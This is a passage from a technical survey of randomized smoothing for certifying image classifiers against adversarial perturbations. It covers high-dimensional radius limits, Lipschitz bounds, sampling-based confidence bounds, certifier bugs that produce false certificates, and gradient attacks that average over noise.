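The general bound becomes loose as $p_1$ approaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper bound for generalised Gaussian noise, which includes Laplace and Gaussian noise and has density proportional to $e^{-|z/b|^q}$ with $q\ge1$. With two classes and $p_1=0.999$, this bound is 3.4 times the Gaussian radius. They also trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of several values of $q$ and found that $p_1$ depended on the variance of the noise but hardly at all on its shape. Changing the shape therefore does not offset the effect of dimension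 by raising $p_1$.

Uniform noise, which gives exact certificates against $\ell_1$ attacks, does much worse against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $r$ can shift the cube of noisy images by $r$ along every axis, leaving only a fraction $(1-r/2\gamma)^d$ of it overlapping the original cube. Keeping the TV distance below 0.5 for an attack of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires $\gamma$ of about 70, a standard deviation of 40. The required noise grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

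Hayes matched the noise to the attack by using generalised Gaussian noise with $q=p$, and derived a certificate from the KL divergence. The certified radius vanishes as $p$ increases, but this result covers only one method and one noise family. For $\ell_4$ attacks on CIFAR-10 with two classes and $p_1=0.99$, the method gives a radius of 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for ordinary Gaussian noise with norm conversion.

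*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the certified radius against $\ell_2$ attacks for any continuous noise symmetric about the origin. The bound is $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of a ball containing slightly more than $p_1$ of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in high dimensions, so the bound stays at about $5\sigma$ as $d$ grows. It shrinks only if the length of the whole noise vector stays fixed.

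Kumar and colleagues suggest avoiding such limits with noise that depends on the input. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove that certificates based only on label probabilities cannot achieve nontrivial accuracy beyond an $\ell_p$ radius of order $\min(1,d^{1/p-1/2})$, even if the noise distribution varies arbitrarily from one input to the next. The proof uses cotype, a property of a norm that relates the lengths of vectors to the length of their sum with random signs. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the radius is of order $d^{-1/2}$, which is 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 on ImageNet, but the theorem holds only up to a constant factor. The theorem limits certified accuracy directly, whereas Blum and colleagues prove a lower bound on the noise, which does not determine how well a network can classify images under that noise.

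### Redundant pixels

Large images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 32 by 32 one and divides the standard deviation of independent noise by seven, so $\sigma=9.0$ becomes $\sigma=1.3$. If the small image is enough for the task, $\sigma$ can grow with $\sqrt d$ without reducing accuracy, and the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius need not shrink.

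Kumar and colleagues tested this earlier argument by Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 images at widths of 8, 16 and 32 pixels with $\sigma=0.12$, higher resolution gave larger certified radii, even for $p>2$. But at $\sigma=0.25$, the $\ell_2$ radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the radii for $p>2$ fell almost as fast as norm conversion predicts. People usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail, so the extra pixels are not merely redundant.

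Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to widths of 48 and 64 pixels and increased $\sigma$ in proportion to $\sqrt d$, from 0.12 to 0.24. Certified accuracy at each $\ell_\infty$ radius stayed about the same, as expected, since enlarging an image adds no detail. Certifying against small attacks is feasible at the original size, where they certified 62.6% of test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.435.

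### Certificates that use derivatives

The radius limits in high dimension apply to certificates that use only label probabilities. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that a certificate can, in principle, avoid these limits by also using the derivatives of those probabilities. With Gaussian noise, the Taylor series of each class probability at any input converges to that probability everywhere. The derivatives of all orders at one image therefore determine the probabilities at every other image, which give the exact region where the top label's probability stays above 1/2.

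A practical method can use only a few derivatives. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derive the largest $\ell_2$ radius that follows from $p_1$ and the length of its gradient. The gain is greatest when the gradient is zero. The radius $R$ then satisfies

$$\Phi\!\left(z-\frac R\sigma\right)-\Phi\!\left(-z-\frac R\sigma\right)=\frac12,\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+p_1}2\right).$$

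This raises the radius from $0.25\sigma$ to $0.68\sigma$ at $p_1=0.6$, but only from $2.33\sigma$ to $2.58\sigma$ at $p_1=0.99$. The gain is small because the gradient can be zero even when the wrong labels occupy just two regions on opposite sides of the image, each with half of their total probability. An attack needs to move the image towards only one of them.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the certificate also requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Estimating this sum takes a number of runs that grows in proportion to $d$. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that estimating the whole gradient would take 10 billion runs for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. So in practice they still divide the $\ell_2$ radius by $\sqrt d$, although 4 million runs per image gave a small improvement on CIFAR-10.

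The method requires no Lipschitz bound on the network, because it estimates the gradient from the noise vectors and the labels they produce. Averaging the network's own gradients would require one because, as Levine and colleagues point out, a rare but very steep region can contribute most of the average and still not appear in the sample. Using derivatives makes the number of runs needed depend on the dimension again.

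### Bounded input sets

Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so one could discard noisy images with values outside that range. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyses Gaussian noise followed by a filter that discards everything outside a fixed set. It proves that the usual Gaussian bounds still hold if the set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The cube of valid images is convex, and one can sample from it by drawing each pixel value from a Gaussian truncated at 0 and 1.

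The noisy values then stay in range however large $\sigma$ is. The theorem of Blum and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes the same noise distribution around every image. But the Gaussian bounds still depend on the attack's $\ell_2$ length, so an attack of size 8/255 still enters them as a length of 1.74 or 12.2.

A sharper certificate in the same paper uses the variance of the retained values. On the cube, where this variance is at most 1/4, it gives a radius proportional to $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$, so the required $\sigma$ grows only as $d^{1/4}$. But the cut-off also weakens the signal. At $\sigma=1.3$, changing a pixel from black to white raises its average retained value by only about 0.05, and this effect shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$. The signal left in each pixel therefore falls as $1/\sqrt d$, as it does with ordinary Gaussian noise.

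The usual bounds can fail for sets that are not convex. Khilji and colleagues find a TV distance of at least 0.0286 for an L-shaped set with $\sigma=0.15$ and a shift of 0.01, which exceeds the 0.0266 given by the Gaussian formula. They also give a one-dimensional example with a filter that keeps only confident answers. Calculating the vote share from only the retained votes gives a certified radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0.10. Including discarded samples in the total gives the correct radius of 0.10.

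### Noise in a low-dimensional layer

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before adding noise. Suppose the noise is added after a map $g$, and let $L_\infty$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g$ with the $\ell_\infty$ norm on images and the $\ell_2$ norm on features. A TV certificate for radius $r$ then requires $\sigma$ above $L_\infty r/1.349$. This formula does not contain the dimension $d$, but $L_\infty$ can depend on it. If a designer knows only the $\ell_2$ constant $L$, norm conversion gives $L_\infty\le L\sqrt d$.

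Even a single feature can reintroduce the full $\sqrt d$ factor. The feature $g(x)=\sum_i x_i/\sqrt d$ measures overall brightness and has an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of 1. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 changes it by 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, which equals the $\ell_2$ distance that the whole image moves.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds noise in a low-dimensional space that excludes statistically insignificant features of the data. With a linear projection, changes along the discarded directions have no effect, so the certified region is unbounded along them. The $\ell_\infty$ radius still depends on the remaining directions, which probably include overall brightness. Adding noise after a linear map also cannot give better accuracy than adding noise to the input with the same $\ell_2$ guarantee.

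A non-linear map can avoid dependence on the input dimension if $L_\infty$ is small. Suppose $g$ has $k$ features, none of which changes by more than the largest change to any pixel value. An attack of size $r$ moves the feature vector by at most $r\sqrt k$. With 16 features, an attack of size 8/255 moves it by at most 0.125, and $\sigma$ only has to exceed 0.093, whatever the size of the image. Khilji and colleagues likewise require a verified bound on how far a learned map's output can move. But if a map has such a bound and separates the classes by a wide enough margin, its predictions can be certified without noise.

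## Computing a certificate for a real network

The certificate formulas treat $L$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ as known, but for a trained network one can only bound them. Underestimating $L$ or overestimating $p_1$ can produce a false certificate.

### The procedure

The following steps certify one image at a target radius $r$ for a network with additive Gaussian noise. The number $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of a false certificate, for example 0.001.

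1. Compute an upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise.
2. Choose $\sigma$ and compute $\varepsilon=2\Phi(Lr/2\sigma)-1$.
3. Run the network $n_0$ times on the image and note the most frequent label.
4. Run it $n$ more times with fresh noise and count the runs, $k$, that return this label.
5. From $k$ and $n$, compute a lower bound $\underline p_1$ that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, and set $\overline p_2=1-\underline p_1$.
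6. If $\underline p_1-\overline p_2>2\varepsilon$, return the label with a certificate. Otherwise abstain.

Steps 1 and 2 run once per network, and the remaining steps run once per image. The single-draw guarantee needs only steps 1 and 2. The stronger test from Cohen and colleagues replaces the condition in step 6 with $\underline p_1>\Phi(Lr/\sigma)$.

In practice one picks $\sigma$ before training, because the later layers have to learn to work under the noise. The bound on $L$ must hold for the final weights, so one either computes it after training or keeps it fixed throughout training.

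If the noise is added to the input, $L=1$ and step 1 is unnecessary. Any rescaling of the pixels must then come after the noise, because dividing every pixel value by 0.25 before adding noise makes $L=4$.

### Bounding L

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, called the spectral norm. A convolution is also a linear layer, but its full matrix is very large. If the convolution wraps around at the image edges, a Fourier transform splits that matrix into one small block per frequency, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among the blocks.

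The usual bound for several layers is the product of their norms. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and if the activation functions in between flatten nothing. Crude bounds on the individual norms make the product much looser. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) took networks with up to twelve hidden layers and bounded their norms with two textbook formulas. The formulas overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$.

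LipSDP gives a tighter bound by treating all the layers together. It searches for the smallest $L$ that satisfies a matrix inequality built from every weight matrix and the fact that each activation function has a slope between 0 and 1. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out, so the result is an upper bound, not the exact constant. The inequality also grows with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews variants that need less computation, including ECLipsE, whose bounds are nearly as tight.

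Local methods bound the constant only near a given input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares several local and global methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs, with a limit of ten minutes. One older method produced no result at five layers, and another failed at twenty. These networks are tiny compared with an image classifier. For ReLU networks on a bounded region, LipMIP finds the exact constant but needs even more computation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts it with CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients. CLEVER scales well and is often close to the true value, but it gives no formal guarantee, so its output cannot serve as $L$ in a certificate.

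A designer can avoid most of this work by building the early layers to have $L=1$. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes three ways of doing so, mostly with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths:

- A penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ during training pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality. It gets only close, so one still has to bound the norm afterwards.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters $\theta$ into suitable weights. For example, $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$.
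- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that no training step leaves it.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. The simplest solution is to add the noise before the first attention layer. The attention layers then belong to $h$, where no Lipschitz bound is necessary.

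### When the computed L is too small

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $M^\top M$ to turn it towards the direction that $M$ stretches most, then measures how much $M$ stretches it. $M$ stretches no vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, if $M$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, its norm is 2. Starting from $(0.1,1)$, the estimates are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98, but starting from $(0,1)$, every estimate is 1.

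Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) pointed out this problem in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* and found exploitable errors in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier handles networks without noise, but it needs the same kind of bound on $L$.

One error was in the code for power iteration, which added $10^{-9}$ to the length of each vector before rescaling it, to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the estimate too small when the weights are small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. The network's behaviour and its true constant hardly changed, but the computed constant fell sharply. The program then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within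 that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

A second error made the program certify, at every radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. A third problem was that rounding made the computed constant zero for networks with extremely small weights.

Their replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It relies on two facts: the norm of $M^\top M$ is the square of the norm of $M$, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Starting from $M_0=M$ and setting $M_{i+1}=M_i^\top M_i$ therefore gives

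$$\|M\|_2\le \|M_i\|_F^{1/2^i}$$

at every step. For the matrix with norm 2, the bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, their program certified 95.74% of test images, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified one. But it took 19 hours to bound $L$ for a CIFAR-10 network, and it covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Murray later ran Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the same network and gave practically the same norms.

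The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers. Murray built a counterexample by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelling it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large intermediate values introduce large rounding errors. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images, but a search showed that 24 of those certificates were false. The same search found no false certificates for the original networks at the standard radii, so rounding matters mainly when someone else has supplied the weights.

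Only rounding before the noise affects the bound on $\varepsilon$, apart from any flaws in the noise itself. If rounding moves the features by at most $\rho$ at every input, replacing $Lr$ with $Lr+2\rho$ in the formula restores the guarantee.

### Bounding p1 by sampling

Each run either returns the chosen label or does not, so $k$ has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

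$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom nj p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\alpha .$$

The solution is the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$, which standard software computes. The bound needs no normal approximation, and it is at or below the true $p_1$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for any number of runs.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs return "cat" and $\alpha=0.001$. The lower bound on the probability of "cat" is $\underline p_1=0.976$, so the upper bound for any other class is $\overline p_2=0.024$. With $L=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.25$, the gap of 0.952 between these bounds is well above $2\varepsilon=0.39$, so the prediction is certified at this radius. With the same runs, the largest certifiable radius is 0.64 using TV distance and 0.99 using the formula from Cohen and colleagues.

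The procedure uses one set of runs to choose the label and a separate set to count how often it appears, as *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does when certifying perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints for recognising altered copies of an image. Reusing the same runs would bias the count upwards. For instance, if two labels were equally likely, the procedure would choose whichever happened to appear more often, and the chance of a false certificate would double from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$.

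If the later layers also add noise, every run must draw all the noise afresh. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) does this for predictors that are random even before smoothing. It needs many probability bounds at once, so it divides the permitted failure probability equally among them.

The same division allows a separate upper bound on $p_2$ instead of the shortcut $\overline p_2=1-\underline p_1$. The shortcut gives nearly the same radius when one label dominates, but it cannot certify an image whose leading label has a probability below one half. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, compared the two on a set of ImageNet photographs. At $\sigma=0.25$ the radii were equal, at $\sigma=0.5$ the shortcut gave less than half the radius, and at $\sigma=0.6$ it gave zero.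 Because 10,000 runs cannot certify the printed radius of 5.89 at $\sigma=0.25$, the radii cannot be in the same units as $\sigma$, and only their relative sizes are usable.

### How many runs a certificate needs

Even if every run agrees, a finite sample cannot show that $p_1$ equals 1. With $n$ unanimous runs, the lower confidence bound is $\underline p_1=\alpha^{1/n}$. The table gives the resulting radii for $\alpha=0.001$ and noise added to the input.

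| Unanimous runs | $\underline p_1$ | Cohen and colleagues' radius | TV radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.15\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ | $1.33\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ | $1.35\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ | $1.35\sigma$ |

The number of runs limits the radius from Cohen and colleagues, and this limit rises very slowly as runs are added. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million unanimous runs. The TV radius is already close to its cap of $1.349\sigma$ after 1,000 runs, so further sampling hardly increases it.

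This is not an advantage of TV distance, because its test needs at least as many runs for any given radius. At $Lr/\sigma=0.5$, the TV test needs 20 unanimous runs and the other test needs 19. At $Lr/\sigma=1.2$, the TV test needs 139 and the other test needs 57.

*Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), which certifies the stability of simplified physical models, uses the rule that if $\ln(1/\alpha)/\delta$ samples all give the same outcome, that outcome has probability at least $1-\delta$, with confidence $1-\alpha$. Showing a probability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples.

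### Abstention

An image near a decision boundary may have a majority label that a small sample cannot establish. With 1,000 runs and $\alpha=0.001$, a label needs about 550 votes before $\underline p_1$ exceeds one half, so a label with 540 votes gets no certificate. With 5,400 votes out of 10,000, the same image gets a radius of about $0.06\sigma$. Abstaining means only that the evidence was insufficient. A certified label can still be wrong, because the certificate covers only stability.

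### The base network's Lipschitz constant and sampling variance

Instead of counting votes, one can average the network's class scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sampling error then depends on how much the scores vary under the noise. Delattre and colleagues bound this variation with the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. If a score $s$ has Lipschitz constant $\ell$ as a function of the noisy values, then

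$$\operatorname{Var}(s)\le\sigma^2\ell^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ belongs to the layers after the noise, so a smaller $\ell$ does not lower $\varepsilon$, but it makes the average score easier to estimate. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\ell=0.4$, the standard deviation of a score is at most 0.1, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for any quantity between 0 and 1.

When scores vary little, a confidence bound that accounts for variance can give a tighter result. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lecuyer and colleagues use for average scores, subtracts 0.019 from the average for 10,000 runs and $\alpha=0.001$, whatever the variance. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Delattre and colleagues use instead, subtracts 0.006 when the standard deviation is 0.1. For plain votes, Clopper–Pearson remains the best choice. With 990 votes out of 1,000, it gives a lower bound of 0.976, while empirical Bernstein gives 0.960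 and Hoeffding 0.931.

Lowering $\ell$ too far is counterproductive because it also flattens the scores and narrows the gap between the top two classes. Delattre and colleagues therefore adjust how the network converts its raw outputs into scores, to balance low variance against a wide gap.

### Three kinds of assurance

Certificates for noisy networks differ in what their guarantee covers:

| Assurance | What it covers | Example |
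|---|---|---|
| Proved for every input | Every image and every permitted change | The bound $\varepsilon$ on the output distribution |
| Proved with high probability | Any particular image, except with probability $\alpha$ over the random runs | A majority label certified by sampling |
| Valid on average | A random image from a fixed population | A proxy certificate, described below |

A sampled certificate requires no assumption about where the image came from, but the chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of attempts. With $\alpha=0.001$, a test set of 10,000 images may contain around ten false certificates. Making all the certificates hold at once with 99.9% confidence requires $\alpha=10^{-7}$ per image, which lowers the radius for 1,000 unanimous runs from $2.46\sigma$ to $2.14\sigma$. At $\alpha=0.001$, someone who can resubmit an uncertifiable image 1,000 times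 has up to a 63% chance of obtaining a certificate for it.

The single-draw bound $R_{\mathrm{adv}}\le R+\varepsilon$ combines a guarantee for every input, $\varepsilon$, with a population average, $R$, so it applies only to that population.

### Reducing the cost

Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 runs on a single graphics card. At that speed, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days. *RRISE* (2026) surveys ways to use fewer runs, such as stopping early on easy images. Stopping as soon as the Clopper–Pearson bound looks good enough would invalidate its guarantee, because repeated checking gives the bound more chances to fail. Confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, allow early stopping while keeping the high-probability guarantee for each image. In a comparison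 by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026), a method based on confidence sequences cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Lin and colleagues' method replaces the layers before the last with a linear approximation around the image, so it doesn't run the network on noisy images. This makes the raw outputs roughly Gaussian. The method then fits a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities, and samples from it. This takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

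The method loses the guarantee for the network in making this saving, because it applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to samples from the Dirichlet distribution, and the confidence level therefore describes only the approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian model when the variance is small, but they don't bound the error of the linear approximation or subtract any error from $\underline p_1$. The approximation is meant for small noise, but on CIFAR-10 a noise vector with $\sigma=0.5$ typically has length 28.

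The reported results suggest that the method's error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling at $\sigma=0.5$ certified 4.8% of images as correct at radius 0.25, while the new method certified 83.4%. A certificate at that radius requires the network to output the correct label in at least 69% of noisy runs. If the network had done so on most images, ordinary sampling with 100,000 runs would have detected it. The method therefore gives a fast estimate but none of the three kinds of assurance.

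*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a proxy certificate with an explicitly weaker guarantee. The proxy runs the network on a single noisy copy of the image and accepts the label if the label's score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, one runs the full sampling certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and chooses a value at which the proxy seldom accepts images that fail the full certificate. The guarantee is that, on average over future images, an attack both changes the label and passes the proxy at most 5% of the time.

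Attacks can raise the proxy's approval rate, so the calibration has to aim lower than 5%. The Gaussian curve that limits changes in class probabilities gives the target:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

At $r=0.14$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this is 2.7%. At $r=0.75$ it is 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 images. The calibration rule counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so the rate is always at least 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

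On ImageNet at $r=0.14$, the full certificate takes 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy replaces the 1,950 with one, for a total of 51. With the proxy, 56% of images passed, compared with 70% with the full certificate. Running the full certificate on images that fail the proxy raises the share to 72%, but takes an average of 829 runs per image. This combination still lacks the full certificate's stronger guarantee, because images that pass the proxy are not checked further.

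The 5% limit is a share of all images, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong without violating the guarantee. These errors may also be concentrated in a rare class. The limit no longer holds if the images in use differ from those used for calibration.

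## Experiments on accuracy and resistance to attack

Experiments on noisy networks report guaranteed accuracy, which is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under a chosen attack, which is an upper limit. The two figures are often far apart in published experiments.

### Guaranteed accuracy for single draws

In 2021, Pinot and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes respectively. They added Gaussian noise to each image during training and prediction, and ran the network once per test image. On CIFAR-10, they report an accuracy above 0.82 on unaltered images and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5. They consider the guarantees insufficient for attacks larger than 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100.

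The experiments use pixel values from −1 to 1. On the more common scale from 0 to 1, attack sizes and noise levels are half as large, so an attack of size 0.5 has size 0.25.

They do not state the noise level used for the 0.45, but one can infer it from the 2019 paper, where Pinot and colleagues list the clean accuracy of the same architecture at several noise levels. The table combines those accuracies with the two risk bounds for single draws. The TV bound subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the clean accuracy, and the tighter bound uses the whole Gaussian curve.

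| $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Size 0.1, TV bound | Size 0.1, whole curve | Size 0.5, TV bound | Size 0.5, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.931 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Only $\sigma=0.5$ comes close to both reported figures. The TV bound then gives $0.824-0.383=0.441$, slightly less than 0.45. The difference may come from a misprint. Pinot and colleagues plot the better of the TV bound and their entropy bound, and the printed entropy bound has $\sigma$ where it should have $\sigma^2$. With the correct exponent, the entropy bound allows a loss of at least 0.393 here, so it cannot improve on the TV bound. With the misprint, it could give 0.45. The claim is true either way, because the whole curve guarantees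 0.47.

The best noise level depends on the size of the attack. Moderate noise gives the highest guaranteed accuracy against attacks of size 0.1, while the strongest noise in the table gives the highest against attacks of size 0.5. On CIFAR-100, noise of 0.5 lowers clean accuracy to 0.553, and the guaranteed accuracy is 0.32 against attacks of size 0.3 and 0.19 against attacks of size 0.5.

### Certified accuracy for majority votes

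Majority votes have a different guarantee: the answer for each certified image stays the same within the certified radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues gave an early demonstration that smoothing works on large photographs, certifying 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.6% on ImageNet and 56.7% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Its method, HyCAS, adds Gaussian noise to the input and randomness inside the network, through random projections and noisy attention. At $\sigma=0.25$, HyCAS's accuracy without an attack is 72.3% on ImageNet and 85.4% on CIFAR-10.

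The comparison with earlier work makes the improvement look larger than it is. Dhar and colleagues' version of plain smoothing certifies at most 36.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below the 49% reported in 2019. Their table also omits a 2023 denoising method that they cite, so it does not show that their results are the best to date.

The proof has a more serious problem. With $\sigma=0.25$, HyCAS certifies 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0. A smoothing certificate at that radius would require $p_1$ to exceed $\Phi(8)$, or fewer than one wrong answer in $10^{15}$ runs, which no experiment could establish. At least the large radii must therefore rely on the paper's other certificate, which divides the gap between the top two average scores by 4. This rule assumes that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of layers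 has a constant of at most 2, and apply the same limit to a stack of blocks. But the constants of successive blocks multiply, so ten such blocks could stretch distances by a factor of 1,024.

The certificates at radius 0.5 could be valid smoothing certificates, which need no Lipschitz bound, but the table does not separate these from certificates that do need one. Until someone separates them, the 2019 result is the safer reference point.

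### Why attacks must average over the noise

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's loss fastest. In a noisy network this direction changes from run to run, so an attack based on one run may fail on the next.

Expectation Over Transformation avoids this by raising the average loss. At each step, the attacker draws the noise $n$ times and follows the mean gradient

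$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x+\tau;\,\xi_i),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise on run $i$. The random parts of the gradients tend to cancel, while the part common to all runs remains.

For example, suppose the random part of each gradient is three times as long as the common part. In a high-dimensional space the two parts are nearly perpendicular, so if the gradient is averaged over $n$ runs, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about $1/\sqrt{1+9/n}$. This is 0.32 for one run, 0.73 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. If the network's scores are roughly linear near the image, an attack based on one run must be about three times as long as a well-aimed one to change the label. Testing a noisy network with single-run gradients can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

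Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), make this argument exact for networks that average their class scores over several runs. Let $f_y$ be the average score of the correct label and $f_c$ that of a rival, both computed with the noise the network uses to answer. If the scores are linear in the input, the attack $\tau$ fails against that rival exactly when

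$$\frac{f_y-f_c}{\|\nabla(f_y-f_c)\|\cos\alpha}>\|\tau\| ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the attack and the direction that closes the gap fastest. If $\cos\alpha$ is zero or negative, the attack fails at any length.

Däubener and Fischer varied the number of runs used to compute each attack from 1 to 1,000. They tested networks with random weights, noisy inputs or random dropout on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack fell in every type of network as the attacker used more runs. The same happened with stronger attacks of 100 steps, although these already average over the noise to some extent because each step uses fresh noise.

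The number of runs used to produce the network's answer mattered much less. Under an attack with 100 runs and an $\ell_2$ size of 1.5, a Fashion-MNIST network with Gaussian input noise of variance 0.1 had an accuracy of 40.6% when it answered from one run and 39.7% when it averaged 100. Averaging raised its clean accuracy from 85.8% to 88.3%. For a CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy under a smaller attack stayed at about 47%. One type of network with random weights improved slightly, from 44.7% to 48.0%.

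The formula explains why averaging has so little effect. As the network averages more runs, its gradient aligns more closely with the attack, which helps the attacker. But the gradient also becomes shorter because its random part cancels, so the product $\|\nabla(f_y-f_c)\|\cos\alpha$ stays the same on average.

This result is compatible with the earlier TV bound for $n$ answers, which weakens as $n$ grows. That bound covers the best possible use of all $n$ answers, while Däubener and Fischer measured how a gradient attack affects one averaged answer.

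### Accuracy under attack with input noise

In their 2019 experiments, Pinot and colleagues averaged over 80 draws of the noise at every attack step. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change to every pixel value within a limit. They used 20 steps and a limit of 0.06, equivalent to about 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another, the Carlini and Wagner attack, searches for a change that causes a wrong label while trying to keep the change's $\ell_2$ norm small.

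They compared noise with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under Carlini and Wagner, 30 steps |
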